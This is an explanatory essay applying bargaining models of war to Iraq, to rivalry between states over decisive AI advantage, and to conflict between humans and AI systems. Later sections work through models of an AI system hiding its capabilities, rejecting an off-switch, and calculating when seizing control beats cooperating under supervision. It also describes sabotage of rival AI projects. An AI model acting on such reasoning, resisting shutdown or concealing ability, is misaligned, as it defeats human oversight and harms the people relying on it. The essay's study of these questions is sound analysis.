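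*Political Bias and War*, by Jackson and Morelli, takes leaders' own interests into account. It defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the country's gains from war divided by the leader's share of its losses. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. A ruler who takes much of the plunder, or who values glory and faces little danger, has a higher ratio. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a ratio below 1 and be more cautious than the citizens.

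Suppose two countries each hold half of a prize worth 1. They are equally likely to win a war, the winner takes the loser's half, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. An unbiased leader expects to gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from possible victory, lose 0.25 from possible defeat, and lose 0.1 from the fighting, so war is worth −0.1 to him. A leader with a bias of 4 counts gains in full but all losses at only a quarter, so war is worth 0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.025 = 0.1625 to him.

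The opponent has an unbiased leader and would pay up to 0.1 to avoid the war. If the biased leader counts a payment in full, as he does other gains, he needs at least 0.1625, so no payment prevents the war. This is true even though both leaders know the odds and the costs and could sign a binding treaty. The bargaining range is empty because the biased leader's personal gain exceeds what the opponent would lose, even though the two countries together lose 0.2.

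| How one leader counts losses and costs | Value of war to that leader | Result if the opponent will pay up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In full | −0.1 | Peace without payment |
| At one half | 0.075 | Peace for a payment between 0.075 and 0.1 |
| At one quarter | 0.1625 | War |

A more destructive war is easier to prevent. If fighting cost each side 0.2, the leader who counts losses at a quarter of their true size would value war at 0.1375, and the opponent would pay up to 0.2 to avoid it. With this degree of bias, payments can prevent war once fighting costs each side at least 0.15.

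The middle row of the table shows that a moderately biased leader can be good for a country. His willingness to fight wins a payment that an unbiased leader could not demand. But if both countries choose such leaders, each leader values war at 0.075, neither will pay the other, and they fight. The choice of leaders resembles a game of Chicken, in which each country wants to be the only one with a biased leader.

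If the leader who receives a payment can't promise to keep the peace, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have 100 each and one has a leader with a bias of 4. A payment of 10 raises his chance of winning from one half to three quarters, so he still attacks, while a payment of 8 barely changes his chance and is enough to satisfy him.

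It is uncertain how much of this applies to Iraq. Lake thought that domestic interest groups contributed to the war, but according to Wüest he doubted that oil companies and military contractors gained enough to outweigh the cost to the whole country. Jackson and Morelli's argument does not require their gains to outweigh that cost, because only the decision-maker's incentives matter. President Bush did not personally bear most of the war's costs, but many presidents who kept the peace would not have borne most of the costs of a war either. Saddam had a stronger personal reason to reject a deal. Exile would have spared Iraq the invasion but ended his rule, and he hoped to survive in power.

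The idea is also easy to misuse, because anyone can explain a war by assuming that a leader had a private reason to want it. In their survey of the causes of war, Jackson and Morelli warn that "rational" means little unless the researcher has a natural way to specify what people want. A convincing test would measure a leader's stake in a war before checking whether he chose it.

### Why the theory does not predict individual wars

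Even a much better theory might not have let anyone predict in 2002 whether there would be a war. *War Is in the Error Term* explains why. A settlement can allow for any advantage that both sides can see, so a crisis must turn into a war because of something that at least one side could not see beforehand, and researchers usually could not see it either. The article compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

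The article also raises doubts about commitment problems as an explanation for war. If a settlement can eventually end a preventive war, governments that foresaw it could have agreed to it before fighting. If no settlement can hold, the war should continue until one side cannot fight, and governments should fear such a war so much that it seldom happens. The invasion of Iraq fits this second case in one respect, because the Americans removed Saddam's government instead of seeking a new promise from it. But Jackson and Morelli cite a finding that almost 70 percent of conflicts end in a negotiated settlement and that almost none completely eliminate one side. This does not rule out commitment problems, because fighting may change the parties' power enough for a deal to hold.

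In the article, Erik Gartzke originally suggested a statistical test. In his numerical example, countries that met Fearon's conditions for war seemed to fight half the time, so a large sample should contain about as many wars as peaceful outcomes. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) later corrected the calculation, in which State A had ignored its own costs when deciding how much to demand.

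In the corrected version, each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. War would cost A 20, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 50. A does best by demanding 65, which B rejects if its cost is below 15, so war follows 30 percent of the time. If A's cost were 10 instead, it would demand 70, and war would follow 40 percent of the time. If A's cost stayed at 20 but B's could be no higher than 25, war would follow 10 percent of the time.

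The model therefore predicts very different rates of war depending on costs that only the leaders know, and sometimes even they don't. A researcher who finds that 30 percent of crises ended in war can't tell whether this confirms the theory. Researchers might still be able to test whether war becomes less common as its cost rises, but a country with a higher cost may also face opponents with different costs, which could confound the comparison.

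### Laboratory experiments

An experimenter can set the costs and decide what each player knows, which nobody can do in a real crisis. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had people bargain over a resource for money while their bargaining strength changed, and varied how likely they were to keep interacting. When future rounds were more likely, bargaining broke down more often and the players wasted more of the resource.

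This is the opposite of Axelrod's model of the trenches, where a longer future helped keep the peace. In the model of preventive war, adding periods can lead to an attack. With two periods, the rising side could keep the peace when the declining side's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.7. With four periods, and a chance of 0.7 in each of the last three, fighting now is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the declining side, but peace is worth at most 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so it attacks. A longer future strengthens the threat of retaliation when the sides' strengths are stable, but it also makes a permanent loss of strength more damaging.

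In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) varied commitment problems and private information separately. Commitment problems sharply increased conflict. When power was already shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's view that researchers had paid too much attention to private information, at least for situations that resemble the experiment.

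These experiments give better evidence about cause and effect than any single war can. They show that people often respond to shifting power as the theory predicts, even though nobody has told them the theory. But the experimenter designed the game to match the model, and the players know its rules and odds. Saddam had to work out what situation he was in, with advisers who were afraid to correct him, and most of the errors that Lake describes arose at that stage.

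### The problem of learning from wars that happened

Lake and Wan (2025) note in *Paradigm Shift* that most older research examined only wars that had occurred. This can make almost any common condition look like a cause. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 disputes involve a shift in power, and that 2 percent of disputes end in war whether or not power is shifting. Then 18 of the 20 wars will involve a power shift. A historian who studied only those wars might conclude that shifting power makes war more likely, although in this example it has no effect. When researchers began to count all the pairs of countries that could have fought, they found that war was rare even between countries with real disputes.

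Statistical studies that include the peaceful cases could still underestimate the effect of power shifts, just as studies of famous wars could exaggerate it. In the theory, leaders respond to the power shifts they expect, but most records of military strength show only the shifts that took place. A list of countries' actual weapons would not show the Iraqi nuclear programme that the United States feared in 2003, because it did not exist. The list would also miss cases in which a threat of war deterred a country from rearming.

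A strong statistical pattern can also have several explanations, as with the finding that democracies have rarely fought each other. Jackson and Morelli suggest that democratic leaders tend to be less biased, and that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if the recipient can promise to keep the peace. Lake and Wan favour the explanation that open political systems reveal more about a country's intentions. The Iraq War doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because both allow a democracy to fight a dictatorship, as Iraq was.

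Lake attributes the war partly to Bush's belief that Saddam was uniquely evil, and notes that President Clinton had not seen Iraq as an equal threat. But the September 2001 attacks came between Clinton's presidency and the invasion, so comparing the two presidents can't separate the effect of Bush's beliefs from the effect of the change in American tolerance for risk. Comparing Iraq with North Korea is more useful. Bush had publicly grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran as an "axis of evil", so hostility alone does not explain why he invaded only Iraq. The difference in expected losses from war probably mattered.

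Debs and Monteiro developed their theory partly to explain Iraq, so its fit with that war is weak evidence for it. In his reply to them, Lake wrote that being able to construct a rational model of a preventive war "does not make it the right model". His own explanation has the same weakness, because anyone who knows how a war turned out can find warnings that its leaders ignored. Leaders who keep the peace probably ignore warnings too, but historians have less reason to look for them.

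Debs and Monteiro defend their theory by arguing that theories rarely predict specific events and should instead identify what makes war more or less likely. Theirs predicts more preventive wars when weapons programmes are harder to detect and when the attacker would lose little by fighting compared with the expected shift in power. Researchers can look for that pattern in cases the theory was not built to fit. Debs and Monteiro also argue that a theory that allows for any kind of mistake by leaders can explain everything and so predicts nothing. They ask anyone who blames irrationality to specify which errors leaders tend to make and in which other wars the same errors should appear. Lake and Wan describe some progress towards this, including models of flawed decision-making and studies of the advisers who supply leaders with information.

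## Rival states and the race for a decisive advantage in AI

In 2003 the United States went to war with Iraq over a weapons programme that did not exist. Several AI companies, by contrast, say openly that they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental tasks. Foreign governments can see the effort, but they don't know whether it will succeed or what the winner would do with such systems.

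Rival states' worst fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. A state with far better AI than anyone else might use it to design new weapons, disable other countries' computer systems or manipulate their politics. It would also have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as technically very demanding. But a government that believes in the danger may act on that belief even if it is wrong. It may also treat private companies as part of a hostile state. The paper cites a finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

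In the two-period model of July 1914, a state with less than an even chance of winning never attacks. A decisive advantage could change this because it might last indefinitely. Suppose two states dispute a good that is available in each of ten periods, and the trailing state has a 0.2 chance of winning a war now and no chance later. Ignoring the costs of war, fighting now is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the trailing state. The leading state can offer it the whole good in the first period, worth 1, but cannot commit to giving it anything afterwards, so the trailing state would rather fight even though it is weak. It might not have to win a war in the ordinary sense if destroying the leader's data centres would preserve the balance of power.

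### A leader that knows its own intentions

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's model of costly signals to this problem. In Fearon's version a state tries to show that it will fight, whereas here the leading state tries to show that it will hold back. The game has three stages:

1. The leader learns whether it is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader would gain by using a decisive advantage to end its rival's independence, and a restrained one would not. The rival knows only how likely each type is. The leader then chooses a signal, which may cost it something.
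2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack hurts both sides and ends the game.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader obtains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose the rival gets 1 if the leader leaves it alone, 0 if the leader subjugates it, and 0.6 if it fights now. If q is the chance that the leader would leave it alone, waiting gives the rival q on average, so it attacks when q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5 the rival attacks, even though half the time the leader would have left it alone.

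The leader's intentions may also change before it gains the advantage. Officials leave office, and people may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the leader is 80 percent likely to be restrained today, but there is a 30 percent chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive. The chance that it will be restrained once it has the advantage is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is low enough that the rival attacks. Even a perfectly honest signal about the leader's present aims would leave the rival unsure of its later ones.

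### Why the size of the prize defeats cheap signals

If peace is worth 0 to the leader and war is a loss of 0.4, a restrained leader would pay up to 0.4 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive leader that would gain 10 by using its advantage would pay up to 10.4, because the same signal would prevent the war and also let it gain the 10. It will therefore copy any signal a restrained leader is willing to pay for, whether the money is spent at once or in unavoidable instalments later.

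Sunk costs usually signal resolve because the most resolved state will spend the most to prove it. This logic reverses when a state wants to reassure its rival, because a state that means its rival harm gains the most from reassuring it.

A public promise of restraint would instead work by penalizing the leader for breaking it. An aggressive leader gains 10 by breaking the promise, so a penalty of 3 would still leave it 7 better off. With a penalty of at least 10, both kinds of leader would make the promise and keep it. The rival would not find out which kind it faced, but it would not need to, because both would show restraint.

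Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. When a country breaks a promise, other governments normally punish it in later dealings, but they could do little to punish a country that dominated them all. Losing money might also be too small a penalty, because a sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

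In one version of the model, an aggressive leader does reveal itself if the penalty is large enough. It refuses to make the promise and accepts an early war, because it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused and risk its rival catching up. This is better for the rival than waiting for an aggressive leader to strike, but it does not prevent the war.

### Deposits and locks

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit, held by a third party, that the leader would lose if it attacked. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, the leader could attack the next day, so they suggest using something the leader could leave there indefinitely. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try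 to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

A stronger measure would make domination impossible. The leader might build AI systems that cannot or will not design devastating weapons. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Even if they did, a system that refused to attack anyone might still invent a technology that an army could use, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. These would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the leader's arsenal and nobody could fool their sensors.

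For the near future, they suggest combining weaker measures. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and give Congress more control over the use of force. Some reforms could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret weapons designed with AI might lead rivals to think the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

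They conclude that the United States would find it very hard to reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that has doubts. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the leader would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the leader is aggressive. The chance that an aggressive leader gets a decisive advantage first is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 percent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 to the rival, well above the 0.6 it would get from fighting.

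But two of those doubts will shrink if the leader keeps making progress. Once the rival is sure that the leader will gain the advantage, waiting is worth only 0.5 to it, so it attacks. Modest reassurance might therefore work for years, then fail when the leader is close to its goal.

Patell and Guest cite forecasts that range from a high risk of preventive war to a very low one. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the lower estimates. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had the bomb, and American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. However, neither case involved a lead that threatened to become permanent.

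### Deterrence by sabotage

In the model, the rival can only go to war or wait, but a real rival could also try to cripple the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed making this threat the basis of deterrence. Under their proposal, states would not seek a decisive advantage because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

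They described a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil the training of its AI systems. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical strikes on data centres came near the top of the ladder, but the three thought these would probably be unnecessary. They argued that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this kind of deterrence already exists.

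Whether the threat of sabotage deters the leader depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a decisive advantage would be worth 10 to the leader and a ruined project would leave it 2 worse off. The leader will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 10/12, or 83 percent, chance of stopping it. A larger prize therefore weakens threats as well as promises. A nervous rival will also be quicker to act if sabotage would leave it better off than war would. If it can expect 0.9 from sabotage instead of 0.6 from war, it will attack unless it is more than 90 percent sure the leader will hold back.

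Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objected that a rival might not see the danger in time. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but a company could get far ahead by finding a better training method, which no photograph would show. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected espionage to fill much of the gap. Large AI projects employ many people and have not been good at keeping secrets. That is reasonable for now, but a government that feared sabotage would have a strong motive to improve its security.

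Deciding what should trigger an attack is harder. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. But the computers that train a dangerous AI system may also run office software and medical research. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about AI that carries out AI research without people, because it might compress many years of progress into one. But companies can hand that research over to AI one task at a time. A rival might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or attack an ordinary business if it acted early.

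Sabotage could also lead to war. A government whose power stations fail may not know whether it faces a limited attack on its AI project or the start of a larger one. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, so the attacker may have to repeat it, and each attack adds to the risk of war, as in brinkmanship.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project and build data centres far from cities. Both steps would make escalation less likely, but governments would still have to judge when to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the proposal against its critics, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility that restraint could build that trust.

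### What happened after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. Earlier attacks had not persuaded Iraq to stop. In April 1979, explosives damaged parts of the reactor awaiting shipment in France, an attack most accounts blame on Israel, and in September 1980 Iranian aircraft bombed the site.

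The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons programme without fully committing to one. International inspectors and French technicians had access to the reactor, so Iraq would have struggled to make plutonium there secretly. After the raid, Saddam Hussein backed a covert programme to enrich uranium instead. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said it grew from 400 staff and $400 million to 7,000 staff and $10 billion. His figures may be exaggerated, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a much larger programme than foreign governments had suspected.

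The raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb, since Iraq did not have one ten years later. Saddam was also at war with Iran and might have expanded the programme anyway. Not every target responds this way. Syria does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

An attack on a data centre would leave the researchers alive, along with their methods and probably copies of their AI systems. The attacked government would have good reason to take over the work from private companies and hide it. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so one would be hard to hide, but a state could spread the work over smaller sites. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, preventive war becomes possible when a state might rearm without its enemy noticing. An attack that drove AI development into hiding could therefore make a later war more likely.

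Israel also faced little risk of serious retaliation when it bombed Osirak. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each could sabotage the other's data centres in return. Osirak is therefore better evidence about how a victim may rebuild than about how a nuclear power would respond.

### When inspection reveals too much

Two states that feared each other's AI projects could agree to limit them and allow inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why such agreements often fail. Inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. If the state can't prove compliance without revealing more than is safe, no agreement is possible, even when one would save both sides money and lower the risk of war.

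Suppose inspectors examine a fraction s of a country's data centres and catch any cheating there. Undetected cheating gains the country 2, and being caught loses it 3. It will comply if 2(1 − s) − 3s is no more than 0, so s must be at least 0.4. Now suppose the agreement is worth 1 to the country, but the inspections expose secrets worth 4s. It will accept only if s is no more than 0.25, so no level of inspection is both acceptable to the country and high enough to deter cheating. If better technology halved the loss of secrets to 2s, the country would accept any s up to 0.5, and the two sides could agree on any s between 0.4 and 0.5.

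One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after 1991. American intelligence officers used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, so he had a reason to fear the inspectors besides any weapons he might have been hiding. Coe and Vaynman also found the trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars and during the Cold War.

Verifying that the leading state in AI is not a threat could be very difficult. A rival would want to know that the leader's known systems cannot be used to help subjugate it and that the leader has no secret ones. Patell and Guest note that checking for secret systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Inspecting the known systems could reveal how to build them, which would help the rival catch up. The rival would also need to keep checking, because anyone with a copy of a current AI system can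 cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The threat of sabotage makes this worse, because an inspector who learns where the data centres are and how they work also learns how to disable them. Chips that could prove they had stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing what they had computed, might ease the problem. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one proposed set of such mechanisms might take several years to develop.

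### American and Chinese talks in 2026

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had announced no limit on what either could build. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI talks at that round of trade negotiations the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

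President Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

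The channel requires much less transparency than a limit on AI development would, which helps explain why the US and China could agree on it. They still have to work out the details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on each side to report its own failures.

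On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced AI systems before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. An outsider would also struggle to check whether a person had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

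The United States and China continued to compete over the underlying technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including Chinese firms' use of them through data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he thought the September agreement might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow.

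The good relations also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump's party had just lost control of both houses of Congress, and his term ends in January 2029. Under Patell and Guest's model, even a Chinese government that trusted Trump completely would have to estimate how his successor would use a decisive advantage.

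## Humans and AI systems as bargaining parties

Rival governments racing to build advanced AI at least know what governments usually want and how they fight. Goldstein asks whether the bargaining model still works when one party is an AI system, or many of them. He accepts that most conflicts do not end in war but argues that the usual reasons for peace would be weaker between humans and AI.

### What kind of AI?

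The argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy. Goldstein assumes that these systems would have goals that conflict with people's, reason strategically and be about as powerful as humans.

He expects AI systems and humans to have conflicting goals because developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, and the reward may not match what they wanted. The system may also learn a goal that fits its training but leads it to behave differently later. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and independence, and people want to control those too. Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it.

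The model applies only if AI systems are neither much weaker nor vastly stronger than humans. A much weaker system would be little threat, and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein thinks there is a wide range of ability between these extremes. A commenter on Goldstein's online summary doubted this. If AI systems went from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, there would be only a few months to bargain.

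### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein uses d for the fraction of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. If the AI side would win with probability p, the bargaining range runs from p(1 − d), the share the AI side expects from a war, to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), the most that humans would concede. The upper end equals p(1 − d) + d, so the range has a width of d.

Suppose the AI side puts its own chance of winning at pA and humans put that chance at pH. No deal is acceptable to both if pA(1 − d) > pH(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to pA − pH > d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI side's estimate has to exceed the humans' by more than 0.25 to rule out a deal. The preprint of Goldstein's article misstates both the range and this condition, but his argument does not depend on the numbers.

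He gives several reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war. Much of the fighting might take place inside computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to an AI system. There would also be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. He recognises that two sides can find the odds hard to judge and still agree on them, so he adds that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, that people are likely to be overconfident, and that both sides would have reason to bluff.

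Overconfidence could easily create a large enough gap between the two sides' estimates. If people think of AI as a tool that cannot fight back, they may put its chance of winning at 0.05 when the system puts it at 0.4. But Goldstein says he assumes both sides act rationally, and by Fearon's strict standard these people would be making an error of reasoning. This part of the argument is a plausible prediction about people, but it is not a rationalist explanation of war.

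Bluffing fits Fearon's account better, although an AI system might want to look weak instead of strong. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a situation in which people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare and can easily hide their ability, all of them do so, including those that share human values. People then learn nothing about a system's capability from a low test score, and even proof that it hid its ability does not show that it is hostile.

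Developers can run copies of an AI system as often as they like and examine its internal workings, which a government cannot do with a foreign army. Goldstein thinks these methods still give little insight into how a system will pursue its goals.

### Growing power

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger, and he gives three reasons. Their accuracy improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly when systems reached a certain size. AI systems may also help design better AI systems, which would speed up their improvement.

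In the two-period model of July 1914, the declining side attacks if its later chance of winning is below 2·p1 − 1, where p1 is its chance now. If humans are the declining side and would almost certainly win today, with p1 = 0.95, the threshold is 0.9. Because a side that is nearly sure of winning now has the most to lose by waiting, humans would attack even if they expected their chance to fall only to 0.85.

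The evidence for a sudden shift in the military balance is weaker than the evidence for steady progress on tests. Goldstein argues that test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war. If that is right, steady progress on tests cannot show how quickly the military balance would change. The speed matters because two sides can reach a bargain more easily during a gradual shift, as Fearon argued in later work that Goldstein cites.

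Humans would also differ from a declining power such as Germany in 1914 because they build the AI systems and could choose to build them more slowly. Germany could stop Russia from building railways only by threatening or fighting it. Slowing down is harder when several companies and governments are competing, because each fears that the others will carry on.

### Bargains over power itself

Some concessions change who would win a war. The islands that Stalin wanted from Finland may have been one such concession. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967 (his preprint says Lebanon).

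An off-switch for an AI system raises the same problem. Suppose humans and the system are dividing resources worth 1 in each of four periods. The system would win a war with probability 0.4, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting immediately is therefore worth 4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.28 to the system. Humans ask it to accept an off-switch, which would cut its chance of winning to 0.05.

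Humans could give the system everything in the first period, worth 1. After that, the system could secure only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per period by force, so humans would have no reason to give it more. Accepting the switch is therefore worth at most 1 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.12 to the system, less than the 1.28 it expects from war, so it would rather fight. War is worth 1.92 to humans, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave each of them half the resources in every period, worth 2 to each. But nothing would make humans keep the deal once they had the switch.

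Giving an AI system the right to improve itself puts humans in the weaker position. If improvement raised the system's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, what humans could secure by force would fall from 0.48 to 0.24 in each later period. They would have to rely on the system's promise not to take advantage of its greater strength.

As Fearon pointed out about land, two sides can trade a source of power in small steps if no single step changes the odds very much. People could, for example, allow an AI system slightly more computing power each year and get something in return each time. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited self-improvement shifts power somewhat, but this argument overlooks the option of trading in small steps. Self-improvement is still an especially hard case, because one small improvement may make the next one much larger. An off-switch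 may be easier to divide, since it could cover some data centres and not others.

### Fewer ways to limit a war

Goldstein also argues that a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit because the two sides would share few focal points. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians and cities. But any AI system might be able to fight, so there might be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return. AI systems might also have no territory, and the data centres they run on might be inside human cities. Tit for Tat also requires each side to be able to respond in kind.

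The contrast may be less stark than this suggests, because data centres and power stations are fixed, visible places and both sides would need electricity. A rule against attacking the power supply might therefore stand out to both.

A lack of limits also makes a war more destructive, but not necessarily more likely. If both sides know that a war would probably become total, the bargaining range is wider and they have more reason to settle before it starts.

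### When would an AI system seize control?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves out bargaining and asks when an AI system would do better by taking over than by working under human supervision. In this model, the system earns 1 in every period it runs and counts each period as worth a fraction w of the one before. While people remain in control, there is a probability h in each period that they will shut it down for good. The system's two options are worth:

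- Cooperating: 1 + w(1 − h) + w²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − w(1 − h))
- Taking over: w + w² + w³ + … − C = w/(1 − w) − C

Here C is what the system loses by taking over, in addition to the first period's earnings. If w is 0.99 and h is 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The system therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75, or almost 49 periods' earnings. A less patient system with w = 0.9, facing a 10 percent risk, would take over only if C were less than about 3.7. With w = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, a system would not take over even if C were zero.

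If a takeover has no cost, the two options are equally good when w = 1/(1 + √h), so a 1 percent risk of shutdown (h = 0.01) is enough to make any system with w above about 0.91 take over.

Saklakov then lets people respond. If the system would lose nothing by taking over, people expect a takeover and try to shut the system down first. Saklakov concludes that peace cannot last unless a takeover would leave the system worse off.

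This conclusion depends on treating the risk of shutdown as fixed. In Saklakov's game, a system that people have decided to trust still faces the same risk as before. If trusting the system meant leaving it on, h would be zero. Cooperating would then be worth 100 to the patient system and taking over at most 99, so it would never take over, and peace would be an equilibrium. If trust only cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the patient system would accept a loss of at most about 8 to take over, down from 48.75.

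In the model, people cannot offer that change. In practice, they might struggle to make the offer believable, because they could change their minds as long as they had an off-switch. If they gave up the off-switch, they would have no protection against a hostile system. The model therefore describes a commitment problem but assumes that nobody can solve it.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the patient system would need more than a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov represents human values by making C enormous, so the result that a system with those values never attacks is true by definition.

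### Trade and legal rights

The case for expecting peace is strong. Most human rivals have coexisted despite secrets and unenforceable promises, so showing that humans and AI systems would have the same problems is not enough to show that they would fight. A war could also destroy the factories and power stations that AI systems depend on, and people would lose everything the systems produce for them.

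Goldstein replies that the human record of peace depends on habits and institutions that AI systems may not share, and on power usually shifting slowly. This is a good reason not to rely on the record, but it does not show how likely a war would be.

In earlier work, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib looked for a way to make peace more attractive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system can expect this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means trying to permanently disable the other side.

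They argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, because the systems already expect to be shut down. Giving them a right not to be shut down would be unreliable, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. The right would also make the systems better off only by making people worse off, so whether it kept the peace would depend on the exact payoffs.

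Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment, but not a treaty between humanity and AI, because after a serious breach there would be nobody left to sue. Each small deal would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

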